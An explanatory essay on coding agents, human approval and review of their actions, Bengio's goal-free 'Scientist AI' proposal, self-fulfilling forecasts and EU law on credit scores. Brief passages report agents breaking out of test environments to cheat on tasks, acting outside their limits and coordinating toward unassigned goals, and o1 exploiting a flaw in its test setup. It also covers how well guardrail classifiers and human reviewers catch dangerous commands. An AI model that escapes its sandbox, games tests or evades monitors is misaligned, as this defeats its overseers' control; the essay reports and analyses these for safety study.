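A language model only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when an ordinary program treats some of that text as commands. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI released in April 2025:

1. The program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, including one that runs commands on the computer. It sends all of this to the model.
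2. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, in a format that the program can read.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs the command and adds the output to the earlier text.
4. The program sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without requesting a tool.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair a failing test. The model might first return a command that runs the test. The program runs the command and sends back an error message that names a file. The model then requests the contents of that file, proposes an edit and requests another test run. If the test passes, the model writes a short report and the loop ends.

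This is nearly the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. Karnofsky was right that it would be easy to write, but he underestimated the demand for it, at least in programming.

Developers can undo most mistakes in code, which is one reason for the demand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About half of the actions were in software engineering. Only 0.8% of the total, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible, such as emails sent to customers. Anthropic relied on its own model, Claude, to classify the actions.

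A classifier's label does nothing until somebody connects it to an action. If a program returns "smoke, 93%", an engineer must add a rule such as "alert the dispatcher above 90%". The engineer chooses the action in advance and can list everything the system can do. With a coding agent, the engineer connects the model to the computer's command line, and it can then request almost any command a person could type there. It might delete files, install software or send data over a network, although nobody planned for those particular actions.

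The limits therefore have to come from permissions. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files they can change and whether they can reach the internet. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

### Approving and interrupting

A developer can also approve each action before it happens, but this takes a lot of attention. Bolin says an agent may use tools hundreds of times before it reports back. If it makes 200 requests and the developer spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 50 minutes, and the developer might do better to write the code alone.

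Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from the user's request until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

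Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners check each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and interrupt when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that experienced users catch the same mistakes beginners catch by checking in advance. An interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it works best when the mistake is visible and the user can reverse it.

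The share of actions with some human involvement was also lower on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones, such as editing a line of code (87%). Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. These questions return some decisions to the user, but the model chooses which ones.

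The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes, so even an unlimited right to interrupt may give them little control during the longest tasks.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Requiring users to approve each action did not guarantee that they checked it carefully either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This figure alone does not show that they were careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

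In a coding experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total only to 943.

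The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences. Anthropic also sells the product, and it reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more changes to their code. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that a long series of similar requests makes people less attentive.

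Many users had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests turned off. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The check is a classifier. If it labels the agent's command "safe", the command runs, and if not, the program blocks it. The user gets the decision back if the program blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session.

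People were much more critical when the agent showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. They may have rejected plans more often to get a different design than to prevent harm, so the figure does not measure safety. But developers understand and care about the choice a plan describes, whereas a permission request often concerns one routine command among many.

### A company that doubled its output

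Developers can also check an agent's work after it has finished. Most companies do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before somebody merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software company whose management had ordered output to be doubled.

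In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output did double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then continued to rise with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level after adjustment for company-wide changes. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

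The increase in output is more certain than how much of it AI caused. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers may use it more because they have more to do. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller estimates that could be due to chance.

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume.

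| For every 100 pull requests before the order | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Human review became less common because there was too much code to review, not because reviewers treated AI-written code more leniently. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with AI-written code were just as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. Toward the end of the study, the company began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

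The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change stayed about the same. After merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers revert a change only after they notice a problem, and fewer of them were reading the code. A security flaw or a confusing design could remain for years without affecting these figures.

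The decline in review extends beyond this company, though it is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it.

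Among contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Since the starting rate was already low, many of these people had always worked with little review. In repositories (stores of a project's code) that were active throughout the period, their rate fell much less, to 40%.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found, by contrast, that developers merged pull requests from all five agents in the study faster, on average, than those from people. This may be because the agents received smaller and better-defined tasks, which would also explain why He and colleagues found longer delays once they compared changes of similar size by the same author.

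### What companies gain

At Cursor, which builds coding agents, agents working unattended in the cloud create 35% of the pull requests the company merges, according to Truell. He expects such agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried a label for AI-written code by the end of the study. The share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

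Large companies in other industries are adopting agents too. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey conducted in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. Coding agents are among the most common kinds, and 31% of respondents from large organisations said their organisation was scaling them.

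Although 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to it, about the same share as in 2025. This gives companies little reason to assume that faster work by individual employees will raise profits. It doesn't prove that agents add nothing to earnings, because the question covers all uses of AI and a company whose gain doubled would count the same as before.

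Agents have also become more expensive to use. At the company with the doubled output, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19. That amount is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, which helps explain why companies accept it. An hour of careful human review would cost more than the agent did, so review is an obvious place to save money.

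### Where delegation falls short

Agents help least where the work depends on knowledge that only the developers have. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by about 44% when they used AI in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated rise was only about 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

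He and colleagues also cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, before the current agents, and the developers worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks. It is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is consistent with the small gain in older code.

According to Anthropic, users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff still did not usually leave it to finish alone.

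In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures more serious than a wasted session. Their agents had acted outside the limits set for them, and both companies paused some of their work while they strengthened their controls.

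## Proposals for advanced AI that predicts but does not act

*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio, describes how some of the agents in the 2026 incidents broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks, and some worked together toward goals that nobody had given them. Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build advanced AI that has no goals. Karnofsky's original proposal was for a tool that would search for the action that best served a user's aim and then report it, while Bengio's system would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

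### A world model and an inference machine

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories, made up of statements about causes and effects, that would explain the available data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

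The world model keeps multiple theories and weights each one by how well it predicts the data and how short it is, with every additional bit of length halving the weight. Suppose two theories fit the data on a new food additive equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state. The first then gets four times the weight, so the weights are 80% and 20%. If the chance of harm is 1% under the first theory and 50% under the second, the inference machine should output about 11% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%). A program that kept only the higher-weighted theory would output 1%.

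The world model learns from observations, without being shown the correct theories. It generates candidate theories, and training adjusts it until it produces them in proportion to their weights. The inference machine can learn entirely from artificial examples that the world model generates, although developers may add real data. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, where the rules fit on a page but can be used to generate any number of practice games for the large neural network needed to play well. They expect such a system to need much less real data than current language models.

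An exact answer would require averaging over more theories than any computer could list, so the inference machine only approximates it. More computing power should make the approximation more accurate. But researchers have so far used these methods only for short theories in particular fields, and a world model may never find the best theory.

Much of the data would be text, which contains lies, mistakes and people's plans. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes converting the text before training, a step it calls contextualization. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the converted record states only that the website made the claim. The system separately estimates, from all the evidence, how probable it is that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on the raw sentence "I must not let them switch me off"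 learns to produce more sentences like it, whereas contextualization turns the sentence into a fact about what somebody wrote, which the system has to explain.

### Why the designers expect no goals

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have little ability to affect the world and no goals. They say a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program that favours winning therefore has a goal, while a classifier trained only to fit its data does not. The classifier acquires a preference if developers artificially count one class twice as heavily as another.

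By that definition, a cancer detector has a slight preference if its training penalises a missed tumour more than a false alarm. Such a detector is hardly dangerous, but developers can instead train the program to give accurate probabilities and leave the weighing of errors to the threshold, which people set and can inspect.

The designers give several reasons why goals should not arise by accident. Training only adjusts the system's parameters to fit a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after somebody reads an answer. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan forward. A theory that encoded a hidden agenda would need a longer description, and ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024.

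Each question also has only one correct probability, given the data and the initial weights, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. If a question assumes something impossible, however, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and any answer would satisfy the training objective. The design includes a check that rejects such questions.

A real network will never be perfectly trained, and the 2026 paper is mainly about the errors that remain. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require the system to misjudge risks many times in a coordinated way, such as helping itself escape human oversight. They prove that, under their assumptions,

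P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training error, *R* is the share of dangerous ones in the group where that share is highest. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C* were instead a billion, the bound would be 1 and therefore uninformative.

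Nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because coordinated errors are rare, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal that favours harm. They say experiments could show that *R* is too large but not that it is small.

They illustrate this with a program that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The checker would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction to let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They say that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because neural networks tend to repeat their mistakes. A checker that underrates slow manipulation in one conversation will probably do so in many others. If one trained checker in 100 had that flaw,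 the probability of all 10,000 mistakes could be close to 1%.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the design, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its most substantial result by late 2026 was the theorem. The argument depends on contextualization, for which the paper gives a set of requirements but no finished algorithm.

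The experiments LawZero lists among its research used existing language models, not a Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by masking part of it or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since some developers use masking during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognise that it is in training. That ability would matter to anyone who relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiments do not test whether a predictor can remain free of goals.

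In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. The 2025 plan also includes an interim version, for which developers would fine-tune an existing language model to estimate the risks of another system's actions. This version would be quicker to build, but the model would have learned by imitating people, which the full design is supposed to avoid.

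### Aguirre's definition and Drexler's services

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, focuses more on which properties a system combines than on how developers train it. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he defines tool AI by the overlap of autonomy, generality and capability. He is least concerned about systems with only one of these properties, thinks those with two need careful management, and wants nobody to build systems that fully combine all three.

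| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| Artificial general intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bidding bot spends money without asking anyone, so Karnofsky would have called it an agent. Aguirre counts it as a tool because it can do only one task and doesn't do it extraordinarily well. His definition of a tool therefore also covers automatic emergency braking. Coding agents that work unattended for hours come much closer to the overlap he wants to prohibit.

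He sets two requirements for such tools. People must be closely involved in the work and make the important decisions. If a system acts by itself, its developers must give a numerical estimate of how likely it is to go wrong and justify it, as engineers do when they publish a machine's expected time between failures.

The second demand is strict. Suppose a developer claims that at most one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful. To support this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 test actions in a row without a harmful one, and the tests must resemble real use. A claim of one in a million requires about three million test actions. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can replace some of this testing, for instance by showing that a person can always shut a program down. Programmers can already prove such properties for short programs, but not for large AI systems.

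The first demand sounds easier but has no numerical threshold for human involvement. Cigna's doctors still decided every claim, but they spent 1.2 seconds on each. A regulator applying Aguirre's rule would have to define involvement, perhaps with a minimum review time or a measure such as the switch rate.

Aguirre would also allow powerful systems made of several parts, none of them close to AGI, as long as people can follow what passes between them. Drexler had worked out a similar idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a specific task, a limited budget and a set stopping time. In drug development, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third predict which are toxic, while researchers choose what to test. If no existing service can do a job, people use other services to develop one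 that can. Together, the services could become as capable as an AGI without any one system pursuing a long-term goal.

Drexler does not rule out agents, but treats them as one kind of product that services can build. He also suggests having separate systems propose and criticise the same plan, so that people need not trust a single adviser. His model describes today's industry fairly well in one respect, since companies sell AI for particular tasks. But every handover between services takes time, and a customer who would rather not choose molecules can buy a program that chooses them. The same change happened in coding within five years.

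In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, published a scenario in which societies choose to hold back from AGI and, as a result, have powerful AI tools for fields such as science and medicine by 2035. The scenario is useful for thinking about what such a choice would involve, but it is not evidence that anyone will make it. Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by holding back, though he concedes that some cures would take longer.

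### A predictor in a loop

Anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by running it in a loop like the ones coding agents use and asking it at each step what an agent would do next. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could do this with Scientist AI, on purpose or by accident.

One proposal uses a second copy of the predictor as a guardrail. The guardrail estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If a safety rule has several plausible meanings, the guardrail considers all of them instead of picking the most convenient. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can audit would handle actions such as searching or using tools. An agent built this way would be easier to inspect than one whose goals are hidden in a neural network.

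However, the 2026 paper acknowledges that a series of individually acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable risk. If the guardrail allows actions with up to a 0.01% chance of harm, and an agent takes 200 of them to finish a task, the chance of harm can reach about 2% per task. The paper's safety theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

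The reply therefore works for a developer who wants a safer agent, but it doesn't stop someone with a copy of the predictor from using it without the guardrail. For scientific work, Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping people in the loop. The system proposes the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, researchers carry them out, and the results are used in the next round of training. A laboratory that wanted faster results could replace the researchers with a robot.

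### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can also affect the world without any loop, because people read its answers. Suppose a program publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw it, and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. The last column below gives the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0.

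| Published probability | Depositors | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | Stay | 10% | 0.18 |
| 60% | Withdraw | 99% | 0.16 |
| 99% | Withdraw | 99% | 0.01 |

A forecast of either a 10% or a 99% chance that the bank will fail would be correct if the program published it. The program cannot choose between them from evidence about the bank, yet its choice largely determines whether the bank survives. If developers also kept whichever version of the program had the smallest error after publication, they would end up with the one that publishes 99% and ruins the bank, even though they had asked only for accuracy.

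Scientist AI's training rules forbid this kind of selection. Developers may not choose a version because of what happened after people read its answers, although they may add those events to the data for a later version. That removes the pressure toward ruin but still leaves two correct answers. The 2026 paper requires a published probability *q* to satisfy

*q* = *Q*(the bank fails, given that the program publishes *q*),

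where *Q* is the predictor's estimate. If several values qualify, the code around the predictor selects one by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful. Here it would publish 10%. This is sensible, but whoever writes the rule is now making decisions about banks.

Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, which cuts the true chance to 20%. If the published chance is lower, they use the road, which raises the true chance to 80%. Every possible forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points. The code can publish the forecast that comes closest to the resulting true chance, or withhold the forecast.

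Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the program how likely an event would be if its answer were deleted before anyone read it. The program then gains nothing from its answer's influence, because the answer has no influence in the imagined case. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed training for this by erasing a randomly chosen share of the answers unread and scoring the program only on those.

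A forecast that assumes nobody will read it can still do harm when people do. Suppose a weak bank has a 60% chance of failing if no forecast is published. Publishing the 60% figure could cause a run and raise the chance to 99%. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system estimate the effects of releasing an answer. That may prevent the harm, but the system would then be helping to decide what people are allowed to know.

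### Goals from hard tasks

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that anyone can build a system that has the capability without the goals. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks strengthens habits that help with almost any task, such as persisting, looking for another route past an obstacle and acquiring useful resources. A system with these habits behaves as if it wanted the result, whether or not its developers intended that.

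One example comes from a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in 2024. The model had to retrieve a hidden text from a server that had failed to start. It found a weakness in the test's setup and used it to start the server with a command that printed the text. Nobody had trained the model to attack the test environment, but it had learned to keep trying.

Bengio largely agrees about systems trained this way, so he wants to train a different kind. OpenAI rewarded o1 for solving problems, while Scientist AI would get no reward for anything it brings about. The o1 example is therefore good evidence about agents but weak evidence about a predictor that learns from fixed data.

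The objection still has some force, because explaining difficult data is hard. The world model has to search for good theories, and part of the inference machine would generate lines of argument that make its answers more accurate. Training will strengthen whatever makes that search succeed. The designers reply that a network with limited capacity would predict less accurately if it also used computation for a plan of its own. This is plausible for an elaborate plan, but less plausible for a general tendency to search persistently, which might improve the predictions.

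The 2025 paper warns that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the risks of goal-seeking, since a plan likely to succeed may include gaining resources or avoiding interference. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a network could contain beliefs it never expresses in its written explanations. The case for a capable predictor without goals will remain mostly theoretical until developers train a Scientist AI and a conventional model of similar ability and test both for goal-seeking.

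### What carries over to narrow detectors

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection hardly applies to a program that scores mammograms. Its developers train it on images with known results, and scoring an image doesn't involve a series of steps in which persistence would help. The objection applies better to systems that are rewarded in training for what people do after seeing their output, such as YouTube's recommendation system.

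A narrow detector that triggers actions automatically can trigger only those an engineer has connected to it. If a utility connects smoke detection to a sprinkler, the system may soak an empty field by mistake, but it won't try to stop the utility from switching it off.

Self-fulfilling predictions are a much more serious problem for ordinary software, especially when it forecasts something that people can still change. Both nH Predict's forecasts and sepsis alerts can help bring about the result that later makes them look correct. Smoke detection carries less of this risk because the smoke is there whether or not a camera detects it. Insurers and hospitals could adopt a method from the proposals for advanced AI and judge a program's accuracy only on randomly chosen cases in which staff never saw the prediction.

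### Who would enforce the limits

All these proposals except Drexler's depend on somebody preventing others from building the dangerous alternative. Bengio and colleagues say that technical safeguards alone cannot deal with misuse, and they call for legislation and international treaties. They don't expect these to work perfectly, and they think people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue one. Scientist AI might then help design that agent, so even its designers may not regard prediction without action as permanent.

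Aguirre proposes the strongest controls. He wants caps on the computing power used for AI systems, enforced partly by security mechanisms in the chips. He also wants strict limits on which powerful models developers may release to the public, because anyone who has a model's files can usually remove its safety measures. Drexler relies more on economics. He expects specialised services to be cheaper and more useful than a single general agent.

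A cap on computing power could limit how capable a system becomes, but it would do little to stop people from connecting a permitted predictor to a loop that acts on its predictions. That takes only a short program. Preventing it would mean supervising how companies use AI as well as how they train it, and companies that save money by removing a human step would have reason to resist.

Caps on computing power would hardly affect hospitals, courts and insurers, whose detection software needs far less of it than the systems Aguirre worries about. A forecast can in effect replace a doctor's decision even if the system that produced it is honest and has no goals. To prevent that, a regulator would have to examine how the organisation uses the output.

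## European law on credit scores and preparatory AI tools

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered whether a company that only calculates a credit score has already made a decision about the person. To answer this, it had to examine how lenders use the score. The case arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses a different test, based mainly on a tool's purpose.

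### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy a consumer is. It uses the behaviour of other people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely the consumer is to repay a loan.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, whom a lender refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only sent information to its partners and that they made the decisions.

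OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU found that the score could meet all these conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", but according to its preamble one "may include a measure", which the CJEU considered broad enough to cover a calculated probability. SCHUFA produced the score automatically. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

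The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract. The bank had formal authority over the loan, but the ruling depends on how much the score determined the decision in practice.

The court wanted to close a gap in protection that would let two companies avoid the duty to explain an automated decision by dividing the work between them. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

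Article 22 prohibits automated decisions by default, even if the person never objects. It allows them only when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one paragraph of Germany's data protection law could authorise SCHUFA's scores, but that paragraph regulates how businesses use scores rather than how agencies create them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the paragraph was sufficient to authorise the scores. If it wasn't, SCHUFA had no legal basis for its scoring.

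### How strongly is "strongly"?

The CJEU gave no percentage. Elsewhere in the judgment it refers to a score that plays a "determining role", which may be a stricter test. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* describes lenders who "rely heavily" on the score, but heavy reliance is no easier to measure.

Refusal rates alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose three banks each hide the credit score from staff in a random half of applications. The table shows how often each bank refuses applicants with low scores.

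| | Refused when staff see the score | Refused when the score is hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Bank B | 96% | 30% | 66 points |
| Bank C | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

Banks A and B refuse almost everyone with a low score. But staff at Bank A would have refused most of these people without seeing the score, perhaps because of their income or existing debts, while at Bank B the score determines most of the refusals. At Bank C the score changes the outcome for three applicants in ten, and it is unclear whether Bank C would count as drawing strongly on the score. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about banks in general and did not require a comparison like this one.

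The test also makes the agency's duties depend on what its customers do. If SCHUFA sends the same score to Bank A and Bank B, it may have made an automated decision in one case but not the other. It could ask banks to promise in their contracts that staff will consider other information, but that would not show whether staff actually do.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a company that both calculates a score and acts on it. The CJEU was concerned about three parties: the applicant, the agency and the lender. A single company has access to its own model, so the information gap disappears. The main question is then whether an employee really takes part in the decision. In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

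### What the customer can learn

A second case concerned what companies have to explain. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

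In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation given to a person whose credit was assessed automatically must let them understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but does not have to hand over the algorithm (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, a court or authority can examine the material in private.

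A formula with hundreds of terms would therefore be a poor answer. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had held her bank account for three years instead of one. She could then check whether the agency had the right opening date for the account. Such an explanation helps people find wrong data, but it comes after the refusal and does not reduce the score's influence on the next applicant.

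SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score for 2026, which uses 12 criteria and a scale from 100 to 999 points. People should find it easier to see why their score is low. But if lenders refuse almost everyone below a certain score, the reasoning in OQ's case would still apply.

The German government also tried to repair the law that the Wiesbaden court had doubted. A 2024 bill would have regulated the creation of scores as well as their use, and barred agencies from using names, home addresses or data from social networks. The governing coalition collapsed that November, before parliament had passed the bill.

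In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let companies use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, a company that relies on this exception has to argue that automation is necessary, which is difficult if its competitors employ people to do the job. The change would not affect the ruling that a score can be a decision, but it would make such decisions easier to justify.

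### What Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts

Apart from its bans, the AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties fall mostly on providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, and less on deployers, the organisations that use it. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, the courts and essential services such as credit.

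Many tools in these areas do only minor work, such as converting file formats. Article 6(3) therefore exempts an Annex III system if it meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Condition | A tool that could qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents as useful or less useful |
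| (b) It improves the result of completed human work | Flags contradictions in a finished document | Replaces the person's plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them | Compares completed benefit checks with similar past cases | Proposes a new assessment based on criteria inferred from past cases |
| (d) It performs a preparatory task | Shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefit | Recommends an outcome for a particular applicant |

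Condition (c) exempts pattern detection only when the patterns are in people's past decisions. It could cover a program that detects when a teacher marks one class more harshly than usual, but not one that looks for signs of fraud in benefit claims, because the fraud program analyses the claimants rather than the officials' decisions.

The person must also have finished the assessment before the program checks it, and the program must not replace or influence that assessment without "proper human review". The Commission says the reviewer should consider both the program's result and the material behind the original assessment. The program therefore has to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it. Because the person judges first, an organisation could measure the switch rate.

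Meeting one of the four conditions makes no difference if the system profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Credit scores and forecasts of whether a defendant will commit a crime are clear examples. A customs program that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and contents does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

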